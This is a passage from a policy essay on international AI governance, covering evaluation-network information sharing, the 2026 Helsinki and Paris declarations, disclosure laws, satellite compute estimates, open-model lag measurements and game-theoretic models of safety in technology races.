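None of the three exercises involved a model that the institutes described as unreleased. All the models they named were open, so anyone could have run the same tests. In the second exercise, Vij and colleagues named both models but did not disclose which of them produced which results. The institutes did not name the models in the third exercise, but they described one closed model partly through its developer's statements about language support, which suggests that it was already on the market. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the third exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

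On the public record, the Network's members exchange methods and results on models that anyone can buy or download, though private exchanges may go further. The members had promised more at their first meeting, where they undertook to share the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", according to Thurnherr. Yet after the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what evaluators should share among the questions members had not settled.

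Governments have shared results on unreleased models, but in a still smaller group. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them, and published reports on both. Adan, Guest and Araujo gave two reasons why the larger group would struggle to do the same. Companies let institutes test their models under voluntary agreements, and may be less willing to sign them if the results will be shared more widely. Some results also bear on national security, and governments might want to share these only with countries they already share intelligence with.

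Olson's theory points to another difficulty. The United States has most of the frontier developers, so it contributes the most valuable information to any exchange and learns the least in return. A large member may accept this for a time because it cares about the outcome, or it may lose interest. American officials helped lead the first joint test but took no part in the third, although the testers used software that an American government centre had written.

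### Thurnherr's three tiers

Ten members may be a good number for sharing some information but too many for the rest. Under Thurnherr's scheme for the British and American institutes, information is worth sharing if it builds trust, consensus or the other institutes' capacity. Before sharing it, an institute should ask whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or raise security risks, and whether the information contains sensitive company property. If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it should hold the information back, at least for now. If the answers are unclear, it should decide case by case.

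| Tier | What the institute should do | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share with all members by default | A definition of what counts as an AI incident | Helps members avoid misunderstandings and is of little use to a rival or a thief |
| "Gray area" | Decide case by case | A forecast of what future models will be able to do | Helps members prepare, but could give a criminal a reason to steal a model |
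| "High trust" | Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with a close ally | Access to a model before its release | A leak could help competitors and cost the institute the developer's cooperation |

She also mentions drawbacks unrelated to leaks. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all make the same mistake, and an institute that has announced a strategy to nine partners will find it harder to abandon. These are reasons for even friendly states to keep some of their testing separate.

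A Kenyan official might choose the group's members differently, since people in Nairobi can use a new model on the day it is released and their government would like some notice of what it can do. Thurnherr would reply that developers might stop cooperating, but she expected institutes to depend less on their goodwill if they gained the power to demand information.

Her tiers also weaken the simple claim that smaller groups are better, because the right size depends on the information being exchanged. For the most sensitive results, the right group may be two states.

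### The calls from Helsinki, Oslo and Paris

Two political declarations in the autumn of 2026 extended the small-group approach from technical institutes to heads of government. Finland and Norway led the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when it was issued on 21 September, and the number of countries later passed 30. The first signatories included Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

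The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and to report serious safety incidents to one another. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to expertise and evaluation they can trust. The request about incidents is the most concrete part on information exchange, but the text specifies no recipient for the reports and no date. Singapore, one of the signatories, has made a separate proposal on incident reporting.

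In their last request, the leaders asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability. A coalition of the willing was trying to start a universal body, much as we might expect from Kahler's account of the post-war institutions.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has fewer states but includes companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the six countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, and others may still join. The signatories accept that no state, company or international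 organisation can manage all the risks alone (text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promise to alert one another to serious incidents, allow outside testing "where appropriate" and provide mechanisms for shutting systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. Google and Meta did not sign.

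The complaint is fair, but the membership improves on the September call in one way. Anthropic and OpenAI know things about their unreleased models that no government knows, so a promise of alerts from them could provide information that a group of states alone would never have. How useful the alerts are would depend largely on what the companies decide is serious. Neither declaration obliges anyone to share test results before a model's release.

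### Those left outside

Small groups leave out most of the people whom AI affects. Their defenders can reply that much of what the Evaluation Network produces is public. A ministry in Accra can download the British and Singaporean testing software, the translated questions and the July 2026 guide without Ghana joining any group. Governments outside the network can therefore use its methods, but these publications don't give them early warning about a particular model.

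Membership does not guarantee influence either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of the three joint tests to identify which institutes designed them and which ran the models. In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, began by marking answers in Kiswahili. By the third test it was writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's institute ran them and supplied the scoring method.

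The automatic judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where hundreds of millions of people speak Telugu or Hindi, is not a member. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, but they do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

National wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. There is no record of Canada running models in the exercises either, and the documents don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. The Network could adopt this with few resources, and it would address more of the objection than adding another member.

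Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a different remedy in 2024, with three classes of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and see everything that members share. Countries with newer programmes would join working groups and see some of it, and universities, companies and other governments could take part as observers. They also suggested that one institute might represent a whole region, so that small countries would not have to pay for their own, and that the Network could offer UN bodies technical expertise and gain some legitimacy from them in return. A tiered group would still be unequal, but a country in the lowest class would at least know what kinds of information it was not receiving and what it had to do to move up.

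The other common worry is that small groups will become blocs. Governments that choose partners they trust will mostly choose allies. Those left out may form their own groups with their own tests, and each side will then doubt the other's findings. Defenders reply that states can belong to several groups at once, and that the groups' memberships overlap but differ. Five of the six states in the Paris Call had also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch, and the signatories of that call don't match any obvious alliance.

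The Evaluation Network is a less reassuring example. In 2024, American officials called its ten founders the "initial" members, which implied that more would follow, but the same ten were still the only members when they met in Seoul in July 2026. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended starting small as a way to grow, and the Network has so far only started small. The two calls have stayed open to new signatories, and the number who signed the September one grew by half or more within weeks, but signing a declaration doesn't require a leader to hand over anything secret.

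## The case that national action is enough

Much of what the Scientific Panel and the Evaluation Network handle is already public, so sceptics can fairly question whether governments need a shared venue for it. Each state could instead test models and regulate companies at home, publish what it learns and read what others publish. No government would have to trust a rival or wait for a negotiation to end.

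### Testing at home, publishing to all

A government can compel a company within its jurisdiction to answer questions, which no UN body can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described four duties that were then emerging. Companies would notify the government before training a frontier model, explain how they protect it from theft, report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and share safety test results. Because training is so expensive, Belfield expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. Governments could withhold advanced chips from any that refused to comply.

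Governments can also test models from other countries. In July 2026, Britain's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking skills of Chinese open models with those of closed American ones. The institute gave each model 70 short problems, the easiest suited to a data analyst and the hardest requiring ten years of cybersecurity experience. It also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

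GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short problems as the best models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models from 2025.

This finding is useful to every government. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban a user, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The lag is roughly how long defenders have after a hacking skill appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one. AISI cautions that the past lag does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

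The American government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a compatible conclusion. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Both governments examined a Chinese model without asking China, and neither needed a treaty to publish its findings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the US also has a voluntary scheme to review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk.

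Publishing findings avoids two problems of small groups, because public findings cannot leak and anyone can read them. Published findings can also show change over time. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models went from completing hacking tasks meant for people with less than a year's experience in 2023 to completing tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience in 2025.

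### What companies must disclose by law

Unlike testing by agreement, legal duties to disclose do not depend on a company's goodwill. The most developed of these duties are in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Several bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress at the end of 2026, but none had become law.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. EU law sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU's other rules, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance another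 way.

| Information | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | Public | Full text to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where the risks call for one |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Public summary at release | Full report to the AI Office, normally before release; public summary on the same condition |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No separate regular report |
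| Serious incidents | Confidential report to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Training data | Not covered | Public summary |

California's law gives the public more information than the EU's, which requires a fuller report but keeps it with officials in Brussels. A regulator in Jakarta can see how a company judges the danger of its models by reading the framework and the summary for each new model that the company publishes under California's law. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of material it left out. From 2027 California's emergency office must also publish a yearly report on incidents, though only with anonymous, combined information.

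The EU rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including Chinese and American developers whose governments did not agree to them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU rules do not cover developers that stay out of the EU market or systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

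The laws also differ in which incidents companies must report. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack, while Californian officials said it fell below their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The brief also points out that the EU does not require companies to share the lessons of an incident across the industry.

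### Counting a rival's chips from space

Laws on companies cannot make a foreign government reveal its computing power, but outsiders can estimate much of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the method in enough detail for others to check it.

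Cottier and Bye started with commercial satellite images. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much computing equipment the building can hold. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment.

Next they had to decide which of the four buildings were running. Some cooling fans left coloured "ghosts" in the images, a sign that they were turning, and water vapour hung above one building's cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks the site, also cites cars parked outside. It lists three as operational, with a combined 170 megawatts.

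Images don't show which type of chip a building contains, so Cottier and Bye used separate estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. From the dates the buildings opened, they estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B. To compare these with American chips, they converted them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100.

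Multiplying 105,000 by 0.76 gives about 80,000, and the older chips bring Horinger's total to roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The margin of error is wide. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 for Horinger. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, that range would put the ratio anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent. The ratio also changes quickly. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 per cent. If Horinger's fourth building opens in late December, as Epoch AI expects, the share will return to about 7 per cent.

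One site is weak evidence about a whole country, so Cottier and Bye checked the result against other evidence. Their estimate would mean that Horinger had used 11 per cent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which is plausible for a leading site. They also searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, though they could have missed a secret one.

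Trade data offer another check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that these shares come from customs records and production data. China's share is lower than the Scientific Panel's figure of 15 per cent, which covers only the largest known clusters.

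A rough estimate can still settle a question when the gap is large. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need as Chinese suppliers will provide it in 2028, its output of computing power would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An official does not need more precise intelligence to judge whether Huawei is about to overtake Nvidia.

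But the location of a chip doesn't reveal who uses it. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic is among the companies that use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it adopts something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, which would also be a national measure.

### Measuring the lag between models

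Computing power is only an input to AI capability, and a country with few chips may use them well. Published models are more direct evidence of capability. The best open models are Chinese, so several groups have measured how long they lag behind the best closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he looked for the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high, and counted the days since the closed model's release. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights, the numbers that make up the model, came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed, so any such figure depends on the date of measurement.

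In October 2026, Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using only tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI has also tracked the lag in general ability since January 2026.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
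| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The four estimates all fall between three and seven months, although they use different tests. They don't show whether the lag in hacking is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025. Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range, but that may be because the tests differ.

These estimates also measure open models, and China's progress only indirectly. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi, but this does not mean that American AI is six months behind. The lag of open models is a good guide to a country's progress only if its developers release their best models openly.

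### What outsiders cannot see

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This possibility matters more than any error in the tests. The gap between two countries' best private models equals the gap between their best public models, plus the leader's private head start over its own public models, minus the follower's head start over its own.

Suppose American companies' public models are three months ahead of Chinese companies' public models. If the American companies also have unreleased models six months ahead of their public ones, and the Chinese companies have unreleased models one month ahead of theirs, the real gap is eight months. If those leads are two months and five months instead, the real gap is zero. Outsiders can measure the public gap well but can only guess how far ahead the unreleased models are. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly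 holding back models far stronger than their public ones, so these guesses could easily be wrong by more than three months.

Disclosure laws narrow this gap a little. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but they go to a state emergency office, and no foreign government has a right to see them. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company.

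The flow of public information can also stop. Belfield's four duties drew partly on a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute such as SB 53 is harder to undo, but foreign readers of the reports have no say in whether it survives.

Even an open and well-meaning government chooses what to release and when. AISI measured the 6 to 10 month lag of 2025 in internal evaluations but first published an analysis of the subject in July 2026. It may have had good reasons to wait, but for most of that time British officials knew roughly how long defenders had before open models caught up, while other governments had to rely on outside estimates.

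Outside estimates are vulnerable too. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's technical documents, and Epoch AI dated one building's completion partly from a local government announcement. Chinese authorities could stop publishing such notices and put roofs over the cooling towers. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles by satellite. This monitoring worked better after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which both sides promised not to interfere with it or deliberately conceal what it was meant to detect.

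States without their own institute also cannot choose what is tested. AISI, for example, tested hacking and warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. Selective publication could also mislead these states without any false statement. If an institute tested ten models, found three dangerous and published only the other seven results, a reader abroad would see no dangerous models.

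### Keohane on institutions and uncertainty

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave a general reason to doubt that separate national statements are enough. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that self-interested states build institutions, even ones that cannot force them to keep their promises, partly because institutions reduce uncertainty by giving states better information about one another.

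He drew on the economist George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will offer at most the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so only bad cars remain. Sales that would have helped both sides never happen.

If a government truthfully announces that its models cannot yet help design a pathogen, a cautious rival will discount the claim, because a government with something to hide would say the same. Keohane argued that institutions can ease this problem by setting common standards of conduct, helping states monitor one another and bringing their officials together repeatedly, so that lying now harms a government's later dealings. He also thought governments need to know each other's intentions and how firmly they hold to their positions.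 Satellite images of the data centres at Horinger cannot show either.

Supporters of national action can reply that domestic law can also punish lying. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. A foreign official therefore has more reason to believe an American company's published risk assessment than a press release. Keohane himself expected open governments to reach agreements more easily than secretive ones.

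The reply works only for companies in countries where people can sue them in independent courts, so it does not cover a government's statements about its own military programme. Keohane's argument also does not specify how large the institution must be. Two states could get most of these benefits by meeting regularly.

### Why national rules weaken in a race

Competition between states weakens national rules. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, classify forms of governance by who governs and at what stage of a technology's life. Governance below the level of the state relies on normative sanctions, such as colleagues' disapproval, and they consider it insufficient when the private reward for a risky action outweighs those sanctions. They find nationally enforced standards promising for the deployment of AI but less workable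 for its development and spread, where states and companies may race to the bottom.

They emphasize three incentives: to free-ride, to cheat and to cut corners on safety. All three can weaken disclosure rules. A state that makes its companies publish loses time and secrets, while a state that demands nothing can still read the results. A developer may misreport its computing power to stay below a threshold. A legislature that fears falling behind may extend a deadline or shorten the list of what companies must report. Each concession would look small, but there would be less public evidence just when rivals most wanted it.

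SB 53 passed during an intense commercial race, so competition doesn't always prevent transparency rules. But that race was largely between companies under the same or similar laws. Such rules would face a harder test if American legislators believed that a Californian report was helping a Chinese developer catch up. Formal models of races differ on whether a better view of a rival always makes competitors more careful.

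Emery‑Xu and colleagues do not conclude that an international body would do better. Great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out in smaller states, and the American government already rejects central control of AI. They add that states would resist an inventory of their AI hacking tools because a cyber weapon depends on secrecy, whereas a stock of shells is just as useful after an inspector has counted it. A government would have the same reason to keep its list from a treaty body as from the public.

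### When national action would suffice

National action is nearly enough today for decisions that depend on models already in use. A hospital authority that wants to know how soon criminals will have better hacking tools can read the British, American and private estimates, and the differences between them would hardly change what it should do. But the authority still depends on the publishers continuing to produce these estimates. Its access would be safer if a law required a national institute to report on a fixed schedule and protected the institute from ministers who dislike a result.

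For decisions about unreleased models, disclosure laws would also have to cover internal systems in every country with a frontier developer, and regulators would need the right and the duty to pass urgent findings abroad. California meets part of the first condition, and the EU meets less of it. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require anyone to warn a foreign government. Countries without institutes would also need a way to request tests, and a willing national institute could offer them one without a treaty.

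Judging a rival's progress is the hardest case for national action. National action is enough only if the rival's hidden head start is too small to change the decision, or if the decision concerns something hard to hide, such as the total supply of chips. American export policy partly meets the second condition, because outsiders can see that Huawei is short of chips. But a defence ministry may have to judge whether a rival's private model is a month behind its own or a month ahead. Its country's laws do not apply to the rival's laboratory, and satellite images of a cooling tower cannot show such a small difference between models.

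## Whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer

A defence ministry that learned a rival's unreleased models were years behind its own could test its models for longer before using them, but if it learned the rival was only weeks behind, it might cut the tests short to stay in front. Keohane's argument that better information helps states cooperate doesn't show which reaction would be stronger. Economists and political scientists have studied the question with mathematical models of races, and a few historical cases and one recent experiment also bear on it.

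### A race between two states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents the most direct model of this problem. In it, two states compete to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system, and a failure would be a disaster for both.

In the model, each state has a research capability, x, which reflects things it cannot change during the race, such as the size of its economy. This capability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each state then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that no disaster occurs if it wins the race and uses the technology.

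Safety slows a state down. Its performance in the race is k = x − s, so a state that trails by 0.45 in capability can draw level by choosing a safety level 0.45 lower than the leader's. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also plays a part. The chance that state 1 wins is

P₁ = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small lead wins. At m = 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning. At m = 10 the same lead gives 73 per cent, and at m = 50 more than 99 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one.

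A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity, or how much the state loses when its rival wins. At η = 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. State 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = s₁ × P₁ + (1 − η) × s₂ × P₂

Suppose η is 0.9, the two states are equally likely to win, and the safety level is 0.8 for State 1 and 0.6 for State 2. State 1's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.43, of which 0.40 comes from the chance that it wins. Cutting safety would make victory more likely but less valuable, so each state has to balance these effects.

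### What each state knows

The model has three versions. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety. This is an extreme case, because a real government has some idea of what it can build. With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. With public information, each state knows both capabilities.

The formulas are simplest when m is so large that the better performer always wins. With public information, the leader's safety level is then min(1, gap/η), the gap between the two capabilities divided by enmity and capped at 1. The leader wins, so the risk of disaster is 1 minus its safety level. The table gives three examples with η = 0.9.

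| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The formula follows from the laggard's incentive to take risks. When the gap is 0.45 and the leader's safety is 0.5, the laggard can win only with a safety level below 0.05. Winning would then be worth less than 0.05 to the laggard, because disaster would be almost certain. Losing is worth 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore takes just enough risk to remove that incentive, and it must take more risk the closer its rival is.

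With private information, a state doesn't know the gap, so it cannot respond to it. In the same limiting case, its safety is x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. Capable states are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak states take more risks.

If two states have capabilities of 1.33 and 1.24 and each knows only its own, the stronger state chooses a safety level of 1.33/1.9 = 0.7 and wins, so the risk of disaster is 30 per cent. If both know that the gap between them is only 0.09, the risk is 90 per cent. Disclosure lowers the risk when the states have capabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, from 50 per cent if the stronger state doesn't know that its rival is far behind to zero if it does.

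Disclosure therefore calms unequal rivals and alarms close ones. Its average effect depends on how often each situation occurs. Applying the limiting formulas to every possible pair of capabilities, again with η = 0.9, gives these overall risks:

| Maximum capability, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
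| 1.8 | 0 | 37% | 42% |

Public information is clearly worse than private information only in the bottom row, where capabilities vary most. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the danger under private information comes from weak states winning, which happens only when both states are weak. As μ rises, this quickly becomes rare. Close races, the source of danger under public information, become rare more slowly.

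The no-information column shows that learning only one's own capability never lowers the risk, a less intuitive result that they prove for any level of decisiveness. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, and it knows that its rival has the same problem. Once states know their own strength, the weak ones start cutting corners.

### When luck matters

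Few real races are so decisive that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with different values of m, which measures how strongly performance determines the winner, setting μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9. Public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and riskier when it was above 6. At m = 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

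As luck becomes more important, cutting corners on safety gives a state less of an advantage. Two states that know they are close in capability respond to this change faster than states that don't know how close they are, because a small sacrifice of safety had made the most difference between close rivals. At very low values of m, there is little risk whether or not states know each other's capabilities, because no state will accept danger for an advantage that luck can cancel.

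An earlier model, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), assumed that the best performer always wins and found that public information is riskier than private when enmity is high. It allows any number of competitors. With two, its formulas are the limiting case of the newer model, which shows that the conclusion can reverse when luck also affects who wins. The warning that rivals can know too much about each other is right when the race is decisive, enmity is high and the range of possible capabilities is wide enough.

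Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Developers build most new models by improving on earlier ones, which suggests that m is high. But it isn't clear what winning would mean when open models match closed ones within months. If a follower soon gets much of what the leader has, losing is less damaging, so η is lower. A government that expects one breakthrough to bring lasting dominance would think that m and η are both high.

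That belief matters because states choose their safety levels according to the race they think they are in. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk. They gave language models as an example and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Those forecasts now look far too slow, so the warning applies more to confidence that a small lead will be decisive than to talk of fast progress.

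The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real race, both sides run risky tests along the way, a danger AI developers already face. An extension of the model therefore includes the loser's safety level. The risk then rises in all three versions, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate the effects of secrecy and disclosure.

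| Information | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own rather than give up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the model's terms, the United States wrongly believed that it was the weak state, and it gambled. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude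 that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

The dates weaken this argument. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built over 95 per cent of them after learning that it was ahead. Missiles are also an awkward example for a model of accidents with a new technology, because much of the missile race was about how many to build.

The atomic bomb raises the same doubt. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Governments can keep racing for reasons that have little to do with the rival's progress, such as the money and careers already committed, and the model does not include these reasons.

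The space race is a better example of a country speeding up after a public demonstration showed that it was slightly behind a close rival. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, each country knew that the other had a satellite programme. But US officials underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American programme only after the launch. An American test failed in December, and the first US satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The case can't show how much danger speeding up adds when an accident would harm both countries, because a failed rocket mostly harmed the country that launched it.

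The remaining cases are less persuasive. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, but it is unclear which capable leader it was close to. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states with the technical ability to build a bomb have not tried, and the known gap between them and the nuclear powers may be one reason. Other possible reasons are that the treaty offers them civilian nuclear technology and that a weapons programme would risk strong retaliation. These cases show that the model's effects can occur, but they do not test which effect is more common.

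### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played as companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

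Players who chose Unsafe bore the risk themselves. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If a player chose Unsafe in half the rounds and the maximum risk was 60 per cent, the chance of a setback was 30 per cent.

The results contradicted both hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

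The clearest pattern was imitation. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Position seemed to matter too. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was ahead and about a third higher for each step behind. But this association with position was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise similar analysis that left out the participant's first choice (p = 0.11). It also seemed to disappear after a participant had chosen Unsafe.

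The evidence therefore does not fully support the study's title. The experiment also did not directly test the effect of disclosure, because every participant could always see the rival's progress, earlier choices and accumulated risk. A version that hid this information from some pairs would test the theory much better. And the setback harmed only one player, whereas the disasters in the theoretical models harm both.

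Still, the imitation effect suggests that the kind of information rivals receive matters. Participants responded more reliably to how careful the rival was than to how far ahead it was. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states learn about capability but make their safety choices without first seeing each other's. A government might be reassured to learn that a rival was testing its models thoroughly, even if the rival was close behind.

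### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

If two rivals want to slow down together, each needs to know whether the other has done so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined how quickly each rival needs to find out. Their model is about firms, but they note that it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

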